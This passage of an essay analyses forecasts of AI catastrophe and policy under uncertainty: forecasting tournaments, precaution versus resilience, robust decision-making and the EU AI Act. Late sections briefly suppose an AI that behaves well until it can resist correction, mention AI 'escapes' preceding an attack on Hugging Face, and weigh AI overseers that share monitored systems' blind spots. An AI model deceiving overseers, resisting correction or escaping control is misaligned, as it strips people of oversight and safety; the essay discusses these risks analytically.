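Stating a forecast as a number doesn't guarantee that people will understand it, though. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who considered herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. They would reserve "optimist" for people whose estimates are about a thousand times lower.

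Hickman's reply gives reasons to write estimates down, but writing them down doesn't make them accurate. The risk could still be large even though the estimates are inaccurate. Narayanan and Kapoor describe several biases that could inflate estimates, such as that people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They leave out biases in the other direction because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions, but where that burden lies isn't evidence about the size of the risk. One reader also asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be so sure that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk, since that claim compares two probabilities of the kind they distrust.

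Taleb, who opposes single-number forecasts of heavy-tailed losses, would rather people prepared for rare shocks than tried to predict them. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers saw no conflict between preparation and prediction. Forecasters in tournaments try to catch as many real events as possible with few false alarms, while Taleb wants warnings of systemic danger even if many turn out to be false. But preparation still requires probabilities, because someone has to judge how likely the danger is to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion, it pays for itself only if the chance of the loss is above 0.1 percent.

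### The tournament of 2022

Tetlock helped organise the largest forecasting tournament on dangers to humanity, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier tournaments on short-run questions, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

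Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so on long-run questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. This method had worked well in a study of COVID-19 policies. It assumes that people who think harder get closer to the truth and so to one another. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this holds when there is so little evidence, and they expect later forecasters to anchor on the published results.

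According to Big Think's *Will AI kill humanity by 2100?*, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median was 12 percent among AI experts and 2.13 percent among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction at 12 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less.

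The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, and even though they were offered money for persuading others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely when no result would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, it reports that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

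Some participants blamed the format, because they had to argue in written comments instead of talking. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that takes such risks seriously, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

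The people who best predicted others' answers gave lower probabilities of extinction. This is weak evidence that the lower figures are right. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone whose view is close to the group's will predict the group well, whether or not the group is correct.

The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. When the organisers surveyed the public about extinction, the median answer was 5 percent for one version of the question and 1 in 15 million for another, which asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. A member of the institute's staff expected wording to sway experts and superforecasters less, but the tournament didn't test this.

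### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the result AI achieved.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
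| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the ratios in the four rows gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress, but only if the four tests are independent. All four results depended strongly on how fast language models improved, so together they may favour that view by little more than the largest single ratio, which is below 4 to 1.

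The experts did worse on green technology. In 2024, machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. The median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Superforecasters expected less change in both fields, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate here. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

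Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A record on such questions doesn't show whether a forecaster understands why disaster is unlikely or always expects things to stay the same.

In the tournament, there was almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and views on existential risk, so neither side can cite the result as proof that the better forecasters agree with them. Luck could still have hidden a real connection, because it partly determines a score based on 38 questions, on subjects as different as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons.

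### Errors in both directions

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Late in 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a very hard programming test would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. One reader noted that the test had only 15 problems, so 33 percent meant solving five.

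The next forecast to miss was on a broader measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* is based on a survey that began on 20 April 2026. Panellists predicted the longest software task that an AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

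Other forecasters have overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, described a rapid path to superintelligence that might end in human extinction. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had run at roughly two thirds of the scenario's pace. A forecaster who misses one year's targets can still have good reasons to expect advanced AI soon, and the group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved its forecasts slightly earlier.

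Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, graded her predictions for 2025 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her predictions were somewhat too high for test scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue. This record doesn't support a rule that everyone underestimates AI, since raising all her forecasts would have made the ones for test scores worse.

None of these misses concerned catastrophe. In May and June 2026, experts on the panel gave a 0.3 percent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). In these forecasts, a catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of the world's population, or more than 800 million people. In another study, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause catastrophe if nobody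 took further action. But that study's threshold for catastrophe was a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The two groups of experts may therefore disagree far less than the headline figures suggest.

### From AI progress to catastrophe

A good record of forecasting AI progress is evidence for only part of a catastrophe forecast. Suppose a superforecaster gets her 0.38 percent by multiplying a 20 percent chance that extremely capable AI arrives this century by a 1.9 percent chance that such AI would cause extinction. After seeing the results on mathematics tests, she might raise the first figure to 80 percent. Her estimate would then be 1.5 percent, half the AI experts' 3 percent, and she could not use the tests to check the 1.9 percent.

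Harford suggests that smaller losses could provide some of the missing evidence. The institute's new dashboard collects AI models' forecasts of harm on many scales, and people can check the forecasts of smaller disasters within a few years. But to use those results to estimate the chance of a global catastrophe, a forecaster must know how quickly the probability falls as losses grow. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance in a decade of an AI disaster that kills at least 1,000 people. If such losses follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.5, the chance of one that kills at least 800 million is about 1 in 9,000. If the exponent is 1, it is 1 in 8 million.

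The dashboard's AI models gave a 6 percent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, three times the experts' figure. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's test of forecasting skill. This supports taking AI forecasts seriously on similar questions, but Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how the success declines on less traditional questions. The doubt about human track records therefore applies to AI models too.

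Short-run questions are more useful when their answers would change people's minds. After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12 percent. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about 1 point.

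Suppose an event is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Seeing it doubles both groups' odds of catastrophe, which takes the worried group from 20 to 33 percent and the sceptics from 0.12 to 0.24 percent. The sceptics would have to see about ten such events, all independent, to go above 50 percent. Skilled forecasters might predict those events earlier than other people would, but the two groups would still have to agree that each event was twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe.

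## Deciding without a reliable estimate

Governments have to make decisions about AI even if worried and sceptical forecasters never agree on the probability of catastrophe. Some writers infer from this uncertainty that developers should have to prove their systems safe. Others infer that governments should leave developers mostly free and prepare for whatever goes wrong. Uncertainty alone can't support both conclusions, so each side must be making some further assumption.

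### The argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that society should refuse any activity that might destroy it unless scientists are nearly certain that the activity is safe. If an activity has a probability p of causing ruin each year, meaning a loss from which nobody can recover, the probability of ruin within n years is

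1 − (1 − p)^n.

A risk of 1 percent a year becomes 63 percent over a century. A risk of one in ten thousand per exposure becomes 1 percent over a hundred exposures and 63 percent over ten thousand. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

This conclusion holds only if the exposures continue and the risk stays roughly as high. If the annual risk starts at 1 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the total never exceeds 10 percent. The argument therefore fits a world where companies keep releasing new models, each with a similar small chance of disaster. It fits less well if the danger comes mostly from a single transition to more capable AI, though that one risk could still be far too large.

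A second argument is that extinction lasts forever, so the loss is infinite and no benefit can outweigh any chance of it. By that reasoning, a 1 percent chance of extinction is as bad as a 90 percent chance, because both give an infinite expected loss. If every option carries some risk of extinction, a government still has to compare the probabilities to choose between them.

Taleb and colleagues also think that people who distrust scientific models should be more cautious. Suppose engineers forecast the highest flood a dam will face, their errors follow a bell curve, and the dam fails if the flood is at least four standard deviations above the forecast. The chance of failure is about 1 in 32,000. If the engineers are twice as uncertain as they thought, the dam's limit is only two standard deviations above the forecast, and the chance rises to 1 in 44. The argument is strong when the best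 guess is that no disaster will happen. But if the forecast flood is two standard deviations above the dam's limit, doubling the uncertainty lowers the chance of failure from 98 to 84 percent. So doubt about the models should worry someone who thinks AI is probably safe and slightly reassure someone who is sure it will kill everyone.

### When every option is dangerous

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because regulation and inaction can both cause harm and a rule against taking unproven risks forbids both. Suppose a new AI model is good at finding flaws in software. Criminals may use it to attack hospitals if the government allows its release, but a ban would prevent hospitals from using it to find their own flaws first. Sunstein suggests that people overlook this problem because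 they notice only some of the risks. One reason is that they dislike losing what they have more than they value an equal gain.

Taleb and colleagues avoid much of the objection by limiting their principle to harm that is irreversible and can spread through the whole system. It doesn't cover crossing a road, which risks one life, because the harm doesn't spread to everyone else. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power, since an accident would stay fairly local, but want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants. If the worst result of banning an AI model is that a few hospitals are hacked, and the worst result of releasing it is extinction, the principle clearly favours a ban.

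The principle gives no clear answer when both options could end in ruin, because choosing between them requires the estimates it was meant to replace. Suppose advanced AI has a 2 percent chance of causing extinction this century, but would lower the chance of extinction by other causes from 5 percent to 1 percent. Building it would reduce the total risk from 5 percent to about 3 percent. If AI's own risk were 10 percent, building it would raise the total to about 11 percent.

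Taleb and colleagues would probably reject using one dangerous technology against other dangers. They prefer to remove the source of a threat, because adding something new to a complex system tends to have unforeseen effects. Kolt and colleagues also start from the unpredictability of complex systems but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They expect AI to operate in too many places for human inspectors to keep up, so automated oversight may become necessary despite its own risks. The two groups disagree on whether an AI overseer would catch more failures than it caused, which depends partly on whether it shares the blind spots of the systems it monitors.

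Sunstein has since defended narrower forms of precaution. His *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) recommends special precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies a similar principle of Sunstein's to AI and concludes that it would justify regulation even without conclusive evidence of an existential threat.

The simplest version of this idea is the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It is attractive when nobody can supply probabilities, because it needs none. But *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which discusses decisions of this kind and mentions AI, warns that eliminating the worst case can impose high costs, sacrifice enormous benefits or create new risks that are just as uncertain. A ban on advanced AI could do all three. A supporter of maximin therefore has to show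 both that AI could be disastrous and that the alternative to AI is tolerable.

Sunstein suggests that regulators facing irreversible harm buy an "option", meaning they pay now for the ability to prevent the harm later. *Radical Optionality* similarly recommends that governments build the institutions they would need to control a very powerful AI system, on the assumption that one could plausibly arrive within ten years. Governments could do this without deciding today whether to stop AI development, but being able to act later helps only if they are warned in time.

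### The cost of waiting

That worry is central to Kolt and colleagues' three proposals. They want regulators to be able to intervene early and on a large scale, to keep changing the rules as evidence comes in, and to act on less evidence than they would normally require. For example, a regulator might tighten a safety standard after interim results from testers who try to make a model misbehave, without waiting for the final report. They argue that in a connected system the harms from delay often multiply, while the harms from acting early often only add up.

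Suppose a fault in a widely used AI system has done $1 million of damage, and the total will double every week until regulators restrict the system. Restricting it costs businesses $2 million a week. Conclusive evidence will take ten weeks to gather. If regulators act now, the restrictions cost $20 million over that time. If they wait for the evidence, the damage reaches $1,024 million.

Now suppose the alarm may be false, in which case the damage would have stopped at $1 million anyway. Waiting saves $20 million for certain but costs an extra $1,023 million if the alarm is real. Acting early is therefore worth it on average if more than about 2 percent of such alarms are real. If only 1 in 100 is real, regulators who respond to 100 alarms will spend $2 billion to prevent about $1 billion of damage.

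The argument still requires a probability, but a rough estimate is enough. A regulator who can't tell whether 10 or 50 percent of alarms are real should still act. The decision depends more on how long the doubling lasts. If the fault can affect only enough customers to do $50 million of damage, acting is justified only if at least 41 percent of alarms are real. And if the evidence will arrive in two weeks, waiting costs at most $3 million and saves $4 million, so regulators should wait even if they are sure the alarm is real.

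The harm from acting early can also compound. If hospitals were using the restricted system to contain an epidemic that doubles every week, the harm from the restriction would double every week too. Kolt and colleagues compare early AI regulation to lockdowns, which work best before a disease has spread. The comparison fits faults that spread by copying or contagion, but many AI harms, such as errors by a single company's chatbot, grow roughly in proportion to the system's use.

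Their proposal to keep changing the rules should also require that the changes follow the evidence, because a rule that is easy to strengthen is usually easy to abolish too. They list an American president's power to revoke an executive order among the ways existing frameworks can adapt, and President Trump used that power in January 2025 to revoke his predecessor's order on AI.

### Surviving the first failure

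*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that precaution is poorly suited to AI because nobody can identify its risks well enough before people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb a shock, limit the damage and recover. Their recommendations include protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, building early warning systems, requiring companies to report incidents and helping defenders use AI. They call these policies "no regret" because they expect them to help whatever AI turns out to be.

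Narayanan and Kapoor also favour riskier measures. Releasing powerful models openly and dividing authority among several regulators would prevent a few companies or officials from controlling AI. They concede that such measures could make a superintelligence harder to control, but still recommend them, cautiously and with readiness to change course. That recommendation is hard to justify without some view of how likely an uncontrollable superintelligence is. They reject numerical estimates of that risk as unreliable, but someone who thought such a system had an even chance of arriving next year would hardly recommend releasing the most powerful models openly. Their policy relies on the danger being unlikely, or at least on people seeing it in time.

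Narayanan and Kapoor compare catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That figure reflected gaps in the measurements, and further observations soon settled the question. They think research could similarly show whether the danger from misaligned AI is real. But the astronomers had time to keep measuring because they knew the date of the possible impact and had seven years to prepare for it.

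In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue against trying to keep powerful AI in few hands. They estimate that freely available models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions delay access only briefly, and a cheaper training method could make them ineffective. A society that relied on restrictions alone would then be badly exposed. They accept that a short delay can give defenders time to prepare. Restricting a model for three months would combine precaution with resilience, but only if hospitals used the time to fix the flaws it had found.

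Their main precedent is the early internet. Computer worms did billions of dollars of damage, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Companies responded with better software, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws, and nobody had to restrict access to computers. But those companies learned from attacks they had survived. Taleb and colleagues object that people can learn how to improve from local failures, but nobody would be left to learn from a global one.

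Suppose the first serious AI failure has a 10 percent chance of destroying civilisation, and people learn enough from each failure they survive to halve that chance for the next. The total risk over a long series of failures is then about 19 percent. More than half of that comes from the first failure, whose risk this learning cannot reduce.

Defenders of resilience can answer that some of their measures, such as vaccine stocks and backup power supplies, would be in place beforehand and make even the first failure less dangerous. They can also expect small failures to come before large ones. If 100 failures of different sizes come in random order, the worst has only a 10 percent chance of being among the first ten. Narayanan and Kapoor add that organisations usually test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so they would find out early if it badly misread its instructions.

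This would not hold for an AI that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and expect AI to help detect it as well as commit it. If they are wrong, people could learn little from a long record of good behaviour. Resilience depends on survivable failures like the attack on Hugging Face, but that attack followed smaller escapes that OpenAI had not learned from in time.

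Resilience also needs a competent government. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that it requires laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and that the American federal government has been bad at all of these. They think this weakness makes restrictions tempting, because a president can impose them alone.

### Plans that work in many futures

Robust decision-making is a more systematic way to choose a policy without settling on a forecast. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, 2013) designed it for cases where people don't know, or can't agree on, how likely the possible futures are or which model connects actions to results. Analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails.

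1. Decision-makers and others affected agree on their goals, the available plans and the main uncertainties.
2. Analysts use a computer model to test each plan under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions.
3. They look for the combinations of assumptions that make a plan fail.
4. Decision-makers compare the plans' costs and weaknesses, and either choose one or design a better one and repeat the process.

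A water agency in Southern California used the method to check its plan for the period up to 2030. The analysts tested the plan in 200 possible futures and counted it as a failure if costs were at least 20 percent above the original estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of them. Most of those failures required three things to happen together: rainfall dropped by at least a tenth, less of the rain soaked into the ground, and climate change cut imported water more than expected. The analysts found this interaction with an ordinary computer model, but a planner who studied each problem separately could easily have missed it.

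They then tested a version of the plan in which managers would check the gap between supply and demand every five years and respond if it grew too large. This reduced the failures to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan with more water recycling and storage, which had 25 failures.

These counts depend on which futures the analysts chose to test, so they are not probabilities. If the analysts had added 400 wet futures in which the original plan worked, its failure rate would have dropped from 60 to 20 percent, even though the chance of drought would have stayed the same. Anyone who picks the plan with the fewest failures is treating the tested futures as roughly equally important, so the method still relies on the forecaster's assumptions, though it makes them easier to examine.

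Sometimes the exact probabilities matter little. In 2007, the US Congress debated renewing a programme that protected insurers against huge losses from terrorism. Two government bodies had estimated that the programme would cost taxpayers money, because they assumed that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack. Lempert and colleagues report that analysts varied 17 uncertain quantities and found that only two made much difference: the likelihood of a very large attack and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. Almost any other assumption about that share reversed the official conclusion, even when the estimated likelihood of an attack varied widely.

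To use this method for AI, analysts would need a model that connects policies to outcomes. It could be as simple as Carlsmith's six steps, tested with many probabilities and with common causes added. They would also need to include the futures that matter and at least one policy that does acceptably in all of them. In the made-up example below, each number is a loss on a scale where 100 is human extinction.

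| Policy | AI stays under control | Criminals misuse AI | AI escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Better defences | 5 | 15 | 90 |
| Strict licensing | 20 | 25 | 60 |

Suppose officials will accept any loss up to 30. If they consider only the first two futures, better defences and strict licensing are both acceptable, and better defences cost less. If they include the third, in which AI escapes control, no policy is acceptable and they have to devise another. The choice depends mostly on whether officials think the third future is plausible enough to include, which is what the worried and the sceptical already disagreed about.

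An adaptive plan for AI would also need something to measure and much more frequent checks. The water agency could measure its shortages and still have time to respond. Even at the slower of METR's two rates, the length of task that AI can complete would grow about 380-fold in five years.

### Foreseeable risks in European law

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which it defines partly by "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, rights or society as a whole. Kolt and colleagues object that this definition largely ignores that risks in connected systems are unpredictable and can cascade. It seems to leave out harms that nobody can foresee, which may be the worst ones.

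The criticism is partly fair, but the full definition is wider than the quoted phrase. It also covers risks that have a significant impact because of a model's reach, and it refers to risks that can spread at scale through the businesses that use the model. The Act presumes a model is capable enough to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, so a regulator doesn't have to foresee a particular harm before the duties apply.

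A developer's responsibility also depends heavily on how precisely it has to foresee the harm. In a Scottish case in 1963, workers had left an open manhole with paraffin lamps around it, and a boy was badly burned when a lamp fell in and exploded. The judges accepted that nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but held the workers' employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. European courts don't have to follow that case, but if they reason similarly, a developer could be responsible for a cyberattack by its agents even if nobody could have predicted the route or the target. A kind of harm that nobody had imagined would still be outside the definition, unless the model's reach was enough to bring it in.

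The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, partly fills this gap. Developers can choose to sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must assess four dangers in their most advanced models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, using what they know about the model and similar ones, including past incidents and near misses. Their tests must include open-ended exploration for unexpected behaviour.

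In effect, the Code tells developers to investigate the branch that fault trees label "all other problems". Searching a model's behaviour should do better than the guesses in the car experiment, because it can turn up problems nobody thought to list. But a developer testing a new model won't have the hindsight that helped OpenAI search its records after the attack on Hugging Face. Because each developer examines its own models, these searches are least likely to find harms caused by interactions between several companies' systems, as in the flash crash.
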